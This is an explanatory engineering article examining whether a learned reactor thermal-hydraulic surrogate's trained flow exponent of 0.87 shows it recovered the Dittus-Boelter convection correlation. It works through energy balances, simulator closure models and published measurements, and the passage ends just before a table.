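# Checking whether a learned surrogate model recovers a known heat-transfer correlation

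## Surrogate models, the Dittus-Boelter relation and the check

A surrogate model is a learned model that quickly predicts what a slower simulator or a physical plant would do. Engineers train it, often as a neural network, on simulated or recorded runs, then use it in place of the original. Since most of its behaviour comes from data rather than explicit equations, its users want evidence that it has picked up the right physics. They often look for agreement with an old empirical law. In thermal engineering, that law is often the Dittus-Boelter relation, a formula for how readily a fluid in turbulent pipe flow exchanges heat with the pipe wall, in which heat transfer rises as the 0.8 power of the flow speed. If a trained surrogate also has an exponent near 0.8, its builders may report that it has learned the physics of convection. Whether that follows depends on where the exponent came from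 and what they mean by "learned".

### Why operators want surrogates

The main reason to use a surrogate is speed. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026), about Purdue University's research reactor, reports that on computing clusters a Monte Carlo simulation, which follows neutrons by random sampling, typically takes 2 hours and a multiphysics simulation 8.6 hours. That is too slow for a digital twin, a model that runs alongside a plant and takes in its sensor readings. The PUR-1 team therefore ran its simulations in advance, moving the control rods in steps of 0.1 cm, and uses surrogates and other reduced models for live estimates.

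Automatic control increases the need for speed. In model predictive control, a computer tries out many sequences of control actions on a model of the plant, picks the best one, carries out its first step and starts again. In *Enhancing Nuclear Reactor Core Simulation through Data-Based Surrogate Models*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2025) built surrogates to control nuclear plants that have to adjust their output to the grid in this way. One of their networks predicts 24 hours of neutron flux in about 4 milliseconds, while a conventional solver takes about 5 seconds. The solver's run time adds up when the controller needs hundreds of trajectories before it can act.

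The same trade-off is common outside the nuclear industry. *Two-stage Residual Learning for Modelling Strength-Informed Optimisation of Thermal Systems* (2026) cites refinery-wide energy optimisation, in which neural networks replace detailed process models that an optimiser would otherwise have to run repeatedly. Heat exchanger operators also have to decide when to clean their equipment, because deposits on the metal surfaces (fouling) gradually impede heat flow. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) uses neural networks to estimate the heat transfer coefficient, which would help them monitor this.

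Often the simulator is also the only source of training data. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) describes a twin for a salt-cooled reactor that nobody has built yet. The twin uses the System Analysis Module (SAM), a code from Argonne National Laboratory that simulates whole reactor plants. SAM is unsuitable for running live in this twin, so it generates data offline and surrogates run live instead. SAM also takes the place of the plant, since there is no real one to measure. Anything such a surrogate learns about convection therefore comes from the formulas in SAM.

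Almukhametov, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Neural ODE Digital Twins for Control-Oriented Reactor Thermal-Hydraulic Forecasting*, also trained their surrogate on SAM, then adapted it to an electrically heated test facility. The surrogate runs about 105 times faster than real time on a single graphics card. It learned an exponent of 0.87 where SAM uses 0.8. They interpret this as a sign of "constitutive learning beyond trajectory fitting".

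### What conservation of energy leaves open

Take water flowing through a pipe whose wall is hotter than the water. Over a short length dx, the heat that the water gains must equal the heat that the wall gives up:

$$\dot m\, c_p\, \frac{dT_b}{dx} = h\,P\,(T_w - T_b)$$

Here ṁ is the mass flow rate, c_p the specific heat of water, P the inner perimeter of the pipe, T_w the wall temperature and T_b the bulk temperature, which is the average temperature of the water passing that point. The heat-transfer coefficient h is the heat that crosses each square metre of wall per second for each degree of temperature difference between wall and water. Its unit is W/m²K.

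For a wall at uniform temperature and a pipe of length L, Lienhard and Lienhard (2020), in *A Heat Transfer Textbook*, integrate this balance to

$$\frac{T_{out} - T_{in}}{T_w - T_{in}} = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{hPL}{\dot m c_p}\right)$$

with h now standing for its average along the pipe. Nothing in the derivation gives h a value. Suppose that 0.15 kg/s of water enters a 2 m length of 19 mm pipe at 40 °C, and that the wall is at 60 °C. If h is 3,000 W/m²K, the water leaves at 48.7 °C, having taken up about 5.5 kW. If h is 1,500, it leaves at 45.0 °C with about 3.1 kW. In both cases the wall loses exactly what the water gains, so energy conservation is equally happy with either number, and would be with any other.

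The motion of the water close to the wall determines h. Heat crosses the thin layer of fluid at the wall mainly by conduction, and turbulence in the rest of the pipe controls how thin that layer is. A simulation that resolved this motion in three dimensions could calculate h from the flow. A plant simulator such as SAM normally keeps only one speed and one temperature for each cross-section of a pipe, so it lacks the detail needed to do this. *SAM Theory Manual* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives this one-dimensional treatment as the reason SAM also requires empirical correlations for friction and for h.

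This kind of formula is called a constitutive correlation, an empirical formula that supplies a quantity the conservation laws leave open. Nuclear engineers also call it a "closure model" because it closes a set of equations that has one unknown too many. The choice of formula matters because the heat-transfer coefficient, h, varies widely. Lienhard and Lienhard list typical values of 45 W/m²K for air and 34,500 W/m²K for water, both at 10 m/s in a 20 mm tube.

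### From flow rate to h

Correlations for h use dimensionless numbers so that one formula can cover many fluids and pipe sizes. The Dittus-Boelter relation uses three.

The Reynolds number, Re = uD/ν, measures flow speed relative to viscosity, where u is the mean speed, D the pipe's inner diameter and ν the kinematic viscosity. The flow is laminar (smooth) at low Re and turbulent at high Re. The Prandtl number, Pr = ν/α, compares how fast momentum and heat diffuse through the fluid, where α is the thermal diffusivity. It depends only on the fluid. The Nusselt number, Nu = hD/k, measures convective heat transfer relative to conduction, where k is the fluid's thermal conductivity. Because Nu contains the unknown h, a formula for Nu in terms of Re and Pr also gives h.

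In its usual modern form the relation is

$$Nu = 0.023\, Re^{0.8}\, Pr^{n}, \qquad n = 0.4 \text{ for heating},\ 0.3 \text{ for cooling}$$

where heating and cooling refer to the fluid. Versions differ in small ways. SAM, for instance, has 0.33 for cooling, according to Hu and colleagues, who put the correlation's uncertainty at ±15%. The exponent on Re is 0.8 in either direction, which is part of what makes it a convenient target for a comparison.

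The example above uses the pipe diameter and highest flow rate of the loops in Almukhametov and colleagues' facility, assuming that their 19 mm is the inner diameter. For water at 50 °C, the calculation below uses Lienhard and Lienhard's values of 988 kg/m³ for density, 5.60 × 10⁻⁷ m²/s for ν, 3.61 for Pr and 0.642 W/mK for k.

- The pipe's cross-section is π(0.0095)² = 2.84 × 10⁻⁴ m². A flow of 0.15 kg/s therefore moves at u = 0.15/(988 × 2.84 × 10⁻⁴), or about 0.535 m/s.
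- Re = 0.535 × 0.019/(5.60 × 10⁻⁷), about 18,200, which is turbulent.
- The water is being heated, so n = 0.4. Re^0.8 is about 2,560 and Pr^0.4 about 1.67, and Nu = 0.023 × 2,560 × 1.67, about 98.3.
- h = Nu × k/D = 98.3 × 0.642/0.019, about 3,320 W/m²K.

With this h in the energy balance, the water leaves the 2 m pipe at 49.4 °C. The correlation has settled what the balance could not. (Strictly, the properties should change a little along the pipe as the water warms up, an effect too small to matter here.)

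### The exponent as a slope

Taking logarithms of the relation turns its products into sums and its powers into multipliers:

$$\ln Nu = \ln 0.023 + 0.8 \ln Re + n \ln Pr$$

For a given fluid at a given temperature, the Pr term is constant, so a plot of ln Nu against ln Re is a straight line with slope 0.8. If the pipe is also the same, Nu is proportional to h and Re to the mass flow rate ṁ, so a plot of ln h against ln ṁ has the same slope. Engineers can therefore use "Reynolds-number exponent" and "flow exponent" interchangeably. This becomes risky when the temperature changes, because warmer water is less viscous and Re then rises even if the flow stays the same.

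In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor, whatever the starting value. Doubling the flow multiplies h by 2^0.8 = 1.74, so in the example, going from 0.15 to 0.30 kg/s raises h from 3,320 to about 5,780 W/m²K. The exponent can also be calculated from those two values of h, as ln(5,780/3,320)/ln 2 = 0.80.

Most relations are not pure power laws, and for them the slope changes from place to place. The local exponent is the slope of ln(output) against ln(input) at one operating point:

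$$\beta(x) = \frac{d \ln y}{d \ln x} = \frac{x}{y}\,\frac{dy}{dx}$$

The local exponent is roughly the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by one percent. It is constant only for a pure power law. In fully developed laminar flow through a pipe with a uniform wall temperature, Nu stays at about 3.66 however fast the water moves, so the local exponent is zero.

The Seban and Shimazaki correlation for liquid metals, which both the SAM manual and the textbook include, is Nu = 5.0 + 0.025 Pe^0.8, where Pe is Re times Pr. The constant 5.0 lowers the local exponent, which is the slope of log Nu against log Pe, to 0.13 at Pe = 100 and 0.71 at Pe = 10,000. Even a perfect copy of this formula would therefore not have a slope of 0.8 at either point.

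The exponent also depends on which output is plotted against which input, so it means little unless both are known. In the heated pipe, doubling the flow multiplies h by 1.74 but multiplies the total heat absorbed by the water by about 1.81, because the water stays cooler along the pipe and more heat flows into it from the wall. The average exponent for total heat is therefore 0.85, even though the simulator's correlation uses exactly 0.8.

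### The check and what a match might support

In its simplest form, the check consists of training the surrogate on data from a simulator or a plant, obtaining an exponent from the surrogate, and comparing that exponent with 0.8.

The middle step can be done in two ways. One is to vary the flow rate fed to the trained model, keep the other inputs fixed, and measure the slope of the response. Many surrogates predict temperatures and don't output h, so for these h must first be calculated from the temperatures using an energy balance. The other is to read the learned exponent directly from the model, which is possible only if the designers included it as an adjustable parameter, as Almukhametov and colleagues did.

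Suppose that the result is close to 0.8. People cite such a match in support of at least four claims:

1. The surrogate's predictions are accurate.
2. The surrogate's sensitivity to flow is right. When the flow changes, the heat transfer that it predicts changes by the right factor.
3. A named parameter inside the surrogate, such as an exponent that the designers called α, has the right value.
4. The surrogate computes by means of the law. Somewhere between input and output it raises the flow to roughly the 0.8 power, and its predictions depend on that step.

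A full check tests accuracy, sensitivity, parameter values and mechanism separately, because each needs its own evidence. Testing accuracy requires measuring errors on runs that the model did not train on, and testing sensitivity requires controlled changes of flow. For a parameter, the check must establish whether the data could have determined its value. Testing a claim about mechanism requires intervening inside the model and observing how the predictions change.

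A surrogate can predict temperatures accurately without recovering the correct exponent. If every test run has the same flow rate, a surrogate that does not respond to flow at all can still be perfectly accurate. Even when the flow varies, outlet temperature may depend only weakly on the exponent. For example, if two models of the heated pipe have exponents of 0.8 and 0.9 and are adjusted to agree at 0.15 kg/s, their outlet temperatures differ by only about 0.12 °C when the flow increases by 20%. The thermocouples in the loops of Almukhametov and colleagues have an uncertainty of ±1.0 °C, so a model that is accurate on data like these might have either exponent.

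A correct parameter does not guarantee a correct response either. In the surrogate of Almukhametov and colleagues, the flow rate scales the heat that the moving water carries along the pipes, sets the strength of heat transfer via the trainable exponent, and feeds directly into the equations that advance the model in time. The overall response to flow depends on all three, so an exponent of exactly 0.8 in the heat-transfer term would not determine it.

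A surrogate can match the Dittus-Boelter relation without computing with it. One example is a table of fifty values of h, calculated from the relation at flows spaced by equal ratios over a tenfold range, with linear interpolation between neighbours. Its local exponent stays within about half a percent of 0.8 across the range, so it would pass any reasonable test of sensitivity to flow, yet it never raises anything to a power. The table gives no values outside that range, whereas the formula can still be evaluated there. This difference matters to an operator who wants to use a surrogate beyond its training data.

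## The reactor surrogate that learned an exponent of 0.87

Almukhametov, Lim, Hu and Liu published their surrogate in April 2026. They intend it for supervisory control of advanced reactors, where a controller needs temperature forecasts for the whole plant, including places without sensors. They argue that it learned physics as well as temperature curves, and their evidence is a few trained numbers, including the exponent of 0.87. What we can conclude from these numbers depends on the plant, the simulator that supplied most of the data, and what the exponents do inside the network.

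### Three loops of water and their simulator

The facility uses four electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. They are arranged two by two in a transparent chamber and supply up to 16 kW of heat to the water in a primary loop. A plate heat exchanger passes the heat to a secondary loop, and another passes it to a tertiary loop, which carries it away. Pumps and a valve set the flow rates, up to 0.15 kg/s, and a motor moves a dummy control rod in the chamber. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same facility. The facility's layout is based on a salt-cooled reactor design by Kairos Power, which is why the pumps are at the top and the pressure is near atmospheric.

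Thermocouples measure the water temperature at twelve points in the loops. None of them measures the temperature inside an exchanger or the average temperature of the chamber, so there are no measurements in the places where heat is transferred.

The digital twin of the loops runs on SAM, the plant simulator. The version that Lim and colleagues describe has 127 fluid nodes and five solid structures. They calibrated it against measurements by adjusting heat-transfer coefficients, friction factors, heat losses and pump characteristics. If the heat-transfer adjustment only multiplies h by a constant, the flow exponent stays at 0.8. In a test with four power levels up to 9.2 kW, the calibrated model's primary outlet temperature was off by 0.67 K on average.

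Almukhametov and colleagues are more guarded about SAM, calling their model an idealised one-dimensional approximation. They report that it diverges from the measurements at high power, which they attribute to three-dimensional mixing in the chamber and heat losses to the room that the model doesn't capture properly. So they used SAM for a first round of training and real measurements for a second, much shorter one.

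The first round used 1,000 combinations of flow rates, heater power and initial wall temperatures, drawn by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the samples evenly over the range of each input, plus 50 edge cases. The sweep produced 700 trajectories, each with 300 seconds of active simulation. Every trajectory includes two disturbances to the heater power or the flows, each ramped over 10 seconds and at least 20 seconds apart. Flow therefore varies between trajectories and within many of them, and the surrogate could not learn a flow exponent without this variation.

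### Seventeen temperatures on a graph

The surrogate reduces all this to 17 temperatures. Each stands for one volume: the heater rods (as a single average), the chamber around them, a stretch of pipe, or one side of a heat exchanger. Twelve of the volumes correspond to sensor readings. The other five, which the designers call uninstrumented, are the chamber and the two sides of each exchanger. (Their table of volumes has an eighteenth entry, the temperature at which water enters the tertiary loop. The surrogate seems to take that one as given, since the forecast results leave it out.)

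These volumes are the nodes of a graph, and a line, called an edge, joins two volumes if heat can pass between them. Some edges follow the water's flow from one stretch of pipe to the next, some cross from one side of an exchanger to the other or from the heater rods to the chamber, and others connect every volume to the room, which is at 20 °C. Liu, Alsafadi and colleagues (2025) had already built reactor twins the same way in *Development of Whole System Digital Twins for Advanced Reactors*, with components as nodes and physical connections as edges.

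A graph neural network first encodes each node's data as a list of numbers, called an embedding. For every edge, a small trained function then computes a message, another list of numbers, from the embeddings at the two ends and known facts such as the flow rates. Each node adds up its incoming messages and uses the sum to update its embedding. Each round of message passing is called a layer. The surrogate has three layers, so information from the heater can reach volumes three edges away before the forecast begins.

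The wiring specifies which volumes can exchange heat, so the network doesn't have to learn this from the data. It still has to learn how strongly each pair interacts.

### The edge that contains the exponent

For edges that cross an exchanger or leave the heater, the designers also prescribed how the strength of the interaction depends on flow. They assumed that h is proportional to the loop's mass flow rate raised to a power α. Each component type r has its own α, which training adjusts along with the network's other parameters.

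For an edge between a source volume and a destination volume, the model first raises the flow on each side to that power (equation 7 in their article):

$$S_{src} = (\phi_{src} + \epsilon)^{\alpha_r}, \qquad S_{dst} = (\phi_{dst} + \epsilon)^{\alpha_r}$$

Here φ is the flow on the side in question, and ε is a small constant that keeps the base above zero when the water stands still. Equation 8 then combines the two sides into an effective conductance, the rate at which heat crosses per degree of temperature difference:

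$$UA_{\text{eff}} \propto \frac{2\, S_{src}\, S_{dst}}{S_{src} + S_{dst}}$$

The fraction is the harmonic mean of the two S values because heat crossing an exchanger must pass through a film of slow-moving water on the hot side and another on the cold side. The resistances of the two films add, like electrical resistances in series, so their combined conductance is h₁h₂/(h₁ + h₂), which is half the harmonic mean of h₁ and h₂. The proportionality sign absorbs the factor of two. Equation 8 simplifies the physics by giving both sides the same constant of proportionality and leaving out the resistance of the metal plate between them.

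Suppose both loops start with the same flow. If both flows double, the conductance rises by a factor of 2^0.87 = 1.83 with the learned exponent, or 1.74 with an exponent of 0.8. If only one flow doubles, the unchanged film on the other side limits the increase to a factor of 1.29 with 0.87 and 1.27 with 0.8. Changing one flow at a time, as the facility's operating rules require, therefore makes the two exponents hard to distinguish.

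Almukhametov and colleagues hard-coded the power law, though not the exponent of 0.8, even though they contrast their approach with hard-coding an empirical correlation. Equation 7 would have returned an exponent whatever the training data contained. If SAM had used a correlation with a constant term, such as the liquid-metal formula of Seban and Shimazaki, training would have produced a single compromise exponent without any sign that a power law was the wrong form. So the result can't count as a discovery that heat transfer follows a power of the flow rate.

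Equation 7 also leaves out temperature. The water in the loops ranges from about 7 to 90 °C, and at a given mass flow the Dittus-Boelter relation gives an h roughly twice as large at the top of that range as at the bottom. Unless other parts of the network account for this difference, some of it could end up in the exponent, because slower water has more time to heat up. Strictly, α is an exponent on mass flow, though the article calls it a "Reynolds-number exponent".

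### Advancing the temperatures in time

After the third layer, the surrogate compresses each node's embedding to half its length. The compressed version, z, is the starting point of a neural ODE: an ordinary differential equation whose right-hand side is a neural network. An ordinary network would jump from the present state to the next one. A neural ODE calculates how fast the state is changing, and a standard numerical solver adds up the change over whatever time step the data happen to have. That suits SAM, which shortens its steps when conditions change abruptly. The equation is

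$$\frac{dz}{dt} = s\left(f(z) + \gamma(z) \odot c(u)\right)$$

where f is a network acting on the current state, c(u) is a learned translation of the plant's controls u, and γ is a set of learned gates that decide how strongly the controls act on each component of z. The factor s scales the whole rate of change. (The article also writes α for s, though it has nothing to do with the exponent.)

A decoder turns the new z into a temperature change for that node. The surrogate adds this to the old temperature and uses the result as input for the next step. A five-minute forecast takes hundreds of steps, and errors carry over from each step to the next. To prepare the model for this, Almukhametov and colleagues began training with single steps and lengthened the runs to 64 steps, about a minute, while gradually replacing the true temperatures with the model's own predictions.

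Training minimises the squared error in the rate of temperature change, scaled for each node. This loss has no term for h or for an exponent, so training did not explicitly target 0.8. During the SAM round, the loss also included errors at the five uninstrumented nodes, because a simulator can supply temperatures anywhere. The exponents therefore came from data that included both sides of each exchanger, which the real facility could not have provided.

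### The exponents and the forecasts

The first layer learned α ≈ 0.87 for the heat-exchanger edges. For the edge from the heater to the chamber, α was between 0.69 and 0.76. SAM used correlations with an exponent of 0.8 for both. The designers focus on the first layer because it works most directly with the physical inputs, whereas later layers receive embeddings that earlier messages have already altered.

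Almukhametov and colleagues tested the forecasts on simulated runs kept out of training. At the uninstrumented nodes, the average absolute error was 0.91 K after 60 seconds and 2.18 K after 300. The errors were larger at the nodes with sensors, at 1.20 K and 3.66 K, even though their starting temperatures were known exactly and those of the uninstrumented nodes were estimates. The largest error, 6.6 K after 300 seconds, was in the pipe carrying hot water away from the chamber. They conclude that the surrogate models heat exchange well and that errors build up mainly along the pipes, where the moving water carries the heat.

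This pattern is mildly encouraging for the heat-transfer edges, but it is weak evidence about their exponents because the forecast errors also depend on everything else in the network.

### How the designers read the two exponents

Almukhametov and colleagues treat 0.87 as recovering the Dittus-Boelter exponent to within about 10%, but they don't say how close a learned exponent must be to count as agreement.

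They read the lower heater values as a sign of additional physics and offer several causes that may act together. The heaters form a small rod bundle, which is a more complicated passage than a pipe. The water in the chamber mixes, and a single node averages over the whole volume. The surrogate also uses the loop's flow rate to describe the flow everywhere in the loop, but warm water near the hot rods also rises by itself, so the pump and buoyancy both drive the flow there (mixed convection). Because buoyancy sustains part of the heat transfer, slowing the pump reduces it less, and an exponent based on pumped flow alone should be below 0.8. In their view, the surrogate is "actively learning interpretable constitutive relationships", and they conclude from the gap between the two exponents that it learned two different sensitivities to flow by itself.

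The direction of the argument about buoyancy is right, but the proposed causes may not all fit. The article reports the exponents alongside the tests on SAM data, before it introduces the second round of training, so they may belong to the SAM-trained model. If they do, only physics that SAM contains can have shaped them. That would rule out three-dimensional mixing in the chamber, which the designers say SAM leaves out. Rod-bundle geometry wouldn't explain much either, because SAM's default correlation for water in a rod bundle, given in the manual by Hu and colleagues, includes the geometry as a constant factor, the ratio of rod spacing to rod diameter. With the ratio of 1.43 that Lim and colleagues report, h is 43% higher at every flow rate and the exponent is still 0.8.

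Buoyancy can also affect h through SAM's choice of correlation. For fluids such as water, SAM by default calculates h from three correlations, for turbulent flow, laminar flow and natural convection, and Hu and colleagues state that it uses the largest value. Once the flow is slow enough that the natural-convection value is the largest, h no longer depends on the pumped flow, and the local exponent is zero.

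A rough calculation suggests that this could happen in the heater chamber. For water at 50 °C and rods 40 °C hotter, the natural-convection formula gives an h of about 1,100 W/m²K. The turbulent rod-bundle formula gives a higher value only above a Reynolds number of about 2,500. With the chamber dimensions in the 2025 description and rods between 10 and 20 mm thick, a flow of 0.14 kg/s corresponds to a Reynolds number between 2,200 and 4,300, so slower runs would often fall below that threshold. If the SAM model kept its default settings, a single exponent fitted across all flows should be below 0.8, and the heater values may simply describe what the simulator did.

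Thermal resistance inside the rods is another possible explanation. The heater node represents the rods' average temperature, so heat has to get out of the rod before it reaches the water. That part of the resistance doesn't change with the flow. If it made up a tenth of the total, the exponent for the whole path would be 0.72, in the middle of the reported range.

Neither effect explains the exponent of 0.87. With the channel dimensions of the 2025 model, the Reynolds number in the exchangers at 0.14 kg/s is about 6,300, far too high for the laminar or natural-convection formula to apply. The resistance of the metal plates would push the exponent below 0.8. The simulated exchangers should therefore have an effective exponent of 0.8 or slightly less, so the surrogate's value is too high.

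The designers also interpret deviations of similar size differently. They take the exchanger value, 0.07 above 0.8, as agreement with the correlation, and the heater values, 0.04 to 0.11 below 0.8, as evidence of physics beyond it. Both interpretations could be correct, but to distinguish agreement from additional physics, one would have to know how much α varies when the correlation holds.

### Tests in which the flow changes

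An exponent on flow matters only when flows change, and the published tests include few such changes. The article mentions four held-out SAM scenarios but describes only two. In one, the heater power rises from 1 to 5 kW while all three flows stay at 0.14 kg/s. In the other, the power is 7.5 kW and the flows change one after another within 20 seconds: the primary from 0.14 to 0.10 kg/s, the secondary from 0.10 to 0.12 kg/s, and the tertiary from 0.07 to 0.14 kg/s.

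The flow-change scenario can partly test the exponent. By equation 8, the conductance of the exchanger between the secondary and tertiary loops should rise by 43% if α is 0.8 and by 48% if it is 0.87. But Almukhametov and colleagues report that forecasts were visibly worse when flows changed fast, which they attribute to heat transport along the pipes. Such errors would easily hide a difference of five percentage points in one conductance.

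The test on the real facility provides even less evidence about how flow affects heat transfer. For the second round of training, the designers cut the experimental records into five-minute sequences, with 30 for training, 9 for validation and 1 for the final test. In the final test, the heater power went from zero to 10 kW, down to 5 and up to 7, and they describe all three flow rates as constant. The flows were at zero for the first 90 seconds, but the heater was off then too, so the exchangers had little heat to transfer. The measured temperatures stayed close to the forecast's uncertainty bands. That is a respectable result after so little real data, but a surrogate with a quite different exponent might have done as well at constant flow.

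### What the article leaves out

The main text omits several results that would help interpret the exponent of 0.87, and the article has no appendix.

- The value of α at the start of training. If it started at 0.8, training moved it away from the right answer. If it started at 0.3, a final value of 0.87 would be much more impressive.
- The spread over repeated trainings. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights can end up with different parameters. The heater's range of 0.69 to 0.76 might reflect repeated trainings or different layers, and the article doesn't specify which.
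- The heat-exchanger exponents in the second and third layers. All three layers contribute to the forecast, so a value from the first describes only part of how the model handles flow.
- The exponents after training on real measurements. These would be the only ones with any input from the physical plant. They may not have moved far, because the designers deliberately set the learning rate of the message-passing layers to a tenth of the rate for the neural ODE and the decoder, in order to preserve what the model had learned from SAM.
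- A run with α fixed, at 0.8 or at something clearly wrong such as 0.4. If the forecasts had been just as good with the wrong value, the data could hardly have determined α in the first place.

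## Choosing the reference relation and finding its own error

Almukhametov and colleagues compared their exponent of 0.87 with 0.8 because SAM uses 0.8. They could also have compared it with the exponent for real water in a real exchanger, which may not be 0.8. A surrogate can be close to one of these values and far from the other, so whoever runs the check first has to choose a reference law and find out how accurate it is.

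### The simulator's formula or the plant's behaviour

The generator law is the correlation inside the simulator that produced the training data. A surrogate trained only on simulated runs can at best reproduce this law, whether or not the law is right. Suppose someone changed SAM so that h rose as the 0.6 power of the flow. A perfect surrogate of that version would have an exponent of 0.6, and one with 0.8 would be a poor copy, even though 0.8 is closer to how water behaves. So if the simulator contains the correlation, recovering it is evidence only that the surrogate matches the simulator.

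Comparing the surrogate with SAM may be enough for an engineer who wants a faster version of SAM, but an operator who wants to know how an exchanger will respond when a pump slows down needs a reference based on measurements, preferably of similar exchangers.

The SAM manual alone isn't enough to identify the correlation that generated the data. Dittus-Boelter is SAM's default for water in pipes, but Hu and colleagues also list a correlation by Notter and Sleicher, in which the exponent on Re is 0.88 − 0.24/(4 + Pr), or about 0.85 at a Prandtl number of 3. SAM users can also enter their own exponents. The simulation's input files show which formula it used.

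Even the default departs from real flow in one range. Because SAM takes the largest of its turbulent, laminar and natural-convection values, it can use the turbulent formula at Reynolds numbers where real flow is laminar. In a heated pipe at 50 °C, the Dittus-Boelter Nusselt number stays above SAM's laminar value of 4.36 down to a Reynolds number of about 370, whereas real pipe flow normally becomes laminar at around 2,300. In between, unless natural convection takes over, the Reynolds-number exponent is 0.8 in SAM and roughly zero in fully developed real flow. A surrogate with an exponent of 0.8 there would reproduce SAM correctly but mislead an operator.

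### Where the 0.8 came from

In work published in 1930, Dittus and Boelter combined their own experiments with earlier data to get one equation for both heating and cooling, according to Meyer, Everts and colleagues (2019) in *Heat transfer coefficients of laminar, transitional, quasi-turbulent and turbulent flow*. The version that engineers now use probably came from McAdams, another heat-transfer researcher, as R.H.S. Winterton argued in a 1998 technical note, *Where did the Dittus and Boelter equation come from?* Williams (2011) found conclusive evidence for this in *If the Dittus and Boelter equation is really the McAdams equation*. McAdams had credited Dittus and Boelter with the practice of evaluating the fluid's properties at its bulk temperature, which may be how their names became attached to the formula.

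Williams also traced the coefficient 0.023 to a formula for friction, which people attribute to McAdams but which was the work of his graduate student E.C. Koo. The link between friction and heat transfer is the Reynolds analogy, which assumes that turbulence carries heat and momentum to the wall in the same way. For a fluid with a Prandtl number of 1, the analogy gives

$$Nu = \frac{f}{8}\,Re$$

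where f is the Darcy friction factor, a dimensionless measure of the pressure lost to friction along a pipe. Koo's formula is f = 0.184 Re^−0.2. Since 0.184/8 is 0.023, substituting it gives Nu = 0.023 Re^0.8.

In this derivation, the 0.8 is 1 minus the 0.2 in a curve fitted to pressure drops. But friction doesn't follow a single power of Re. SAM uses the Blasius formula, f = 0.316 Re^−0.25, for Reynolds numbers between 3,000 and 30,000, and Koo's formula above that. Applying the same analogy to the Blasius formula gives an exponent of 0.75, so the exponent depends partly on the range of flows used for the fit.

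### How far measurements depart from the formula

Engineers commonly quote the Dittus-Boelter relation as valid for Reynolds numbers of at least 10,000, Prandtl numbers from 0.6 to 160 and pipes at least 60 diameters long, with deviations from data of about 20%. Published limits vary. Hu and colleagues require a length of only 10 diameters but set the lowest Reynolds number at 100,000. The 100,000 may be a misprint, since their rod-bundle version of the same formula starts at 6,000. Meyer and colleagues give a range of 3,000 to 1,000,000. They also looked for the measurements behind the well-known correlations, and the data they could trace to Dittus and Boelter only reach a Reynolds number of about 51,000, so much of the stated range seems to be extrapolation.

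To test the correlations, Meyer and colleagues made 1,180 measurements in smooth tubes of 4 to 19 mm, almost all with water, at Reynolds numbers from 2,445 to about 221,000. The Dittus-Boelter relation's predictions differed from the measured Nusselt numbers by 14% on average, and by more than 20% for about a quarter of the points. On older published data, which include gases and oils, the average error was 17%. The relation was particularly inaccurate at low Reynolds numbers, in what they call quasi-turbulent flow.

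A formula that predicts h to within 20% can have an exponent that is exactly right or very wrong. The exponent is exactly right if the formula is 20% too low at every Reynolds number. But if it is 20% too low at a Reynolds number of 10,000 and 20% too high at 100,000, its average exponent over that range is too high by log₁₀(1.2/0.8), or 0.18.

In the same study, Colburn's correlation, which also has a Reynolds-number exponent of 0.8, differed from the new measurements by 7.0% on average. A power law that Meyer and colleagues derived themselves, Nu = 0.013 Re^0.867 Pr^(1/3), differed from them by 6.4%. The exponent is not the only difference between the two formulas, since Colburn also evaluated the fluid's properties at a different temperature. Even with more than a thousand careful measurements, average error gives very little basis for choosing between 0.8 and 0.867, so the slope of the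 data needs to be examined separately.

### The exponent for water

Taler and Taler (2017), in *Simple heat transfer correlations for turbulent tube flow*, fitted separate power laws to three ranges of the Prandtl number, all for Reynolds numbers from 3,000 to 1,000,000. The exponent on the Reynolds number is 0.8018 for Prandtl numbers from 0.1 to 1, 0.8413 from 1 to 3, and 0.8991 from 3 to 1,000. Gases fall in the first range, and water moves from the third to the second as it warms past about 60 °C. Taken literally, the fits would make the exponent for water drop abruptly from 0.90 to 0.84 at that temperature, but real water shows no such sudden change.

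The fitting method also affects these values. Taler and Taler minimised the squared errors in Nu itself, which gives large values the most weight. At a Prandtl number of 3, Nu is roughly 57 at a Reynolds number of 10,000 and 2,900 at 1,000,000, so a 10% error at the higher Reynolds number counts about 2,500 times as much as a 10% error at the lower one. The fitted exponent therefore mostly describes flow at high Reynolds numbers. For the same Prandtl number, the slope of ln Nu against ln Re in their tabulated values is about 0.75 between Reynolds numbers of 3,000 and 10,000, about 0.80 between 10,000 and 30,000, and about 0.85 between 100,000 and 1,000,000. Fitting ln Nu instead would weight equal percentage errors equally.

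A formula by Gnielinski makes it possible to calculate the slope at any point. Jaćimović and Genić (2026), in *A New Approach to Correlate Heat Transfer Data for Turbulent Flow*, give it with the friction factor for smooth pipes. Without its corrections for pipe length and wall temperature, it is

$$Nu = \frac{(f/8)(Re-1000)\,Pr}{1+12.7\sqrt{f/8}\,(Pr^{2/3}-1)}, \qquad f = (0.79\ln Re - 1.64)^{-2}$$

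To get the local exponent, take the logarithm of Nu and differentiate with respect to ln Re, with Pr constant. The factor Re − 1000 contributes Re/(Re − 1000), which is above 1. The friction factor falls as Re rises, and its own slope is −1.58√f. Because f also appears in the denominator, part of that fall cancels. Writing D for the whole denominator, the result is

$$\beta = \frac{Re}{Re-1000} - 0.79\sqrt{f}\left(1+\frac{1}{D}\right)$$

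At a Reynolds number of 10,000 and a Prandtl number of 3, √f is 0.177 and D is 1.86. The exponent is then 1.111 − 0.140 × 1.538, or 0.90. The same calculation gives the other values below.

| Reynolds number | Pr = 0.7 (air) | Pr = 3 (water at 60 °C) | Pr = 7 (water at 20 °C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 100,000 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

An exponent of 0.8 is about right for air but too low for water. Any single exponent for water is an approximation, because the slope changes with both flow and temperature.

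Gnielinski's formula differs from the measurements of Meyer and colleagues by 8% on average, but Jaćimović and Genić found a root-mean-square error of 21.8% when they compared it with 915 measurements from older literature. Some of that error is probably scatter in the old data, whose uncertainties nobody reported. One can check the formula's slopes against those of a formula that Meyer and colleagues fitted to their own measurements. In the fitted formula, Nu is proportional to Re^−0.25 (Re − 500)^1.07, apart from the Prandtl-number factors. 95% of their measurements lie within 10% of it. The table below gives the average exponents over three ranges, with a Prandtl number of 3 for the first two columns.

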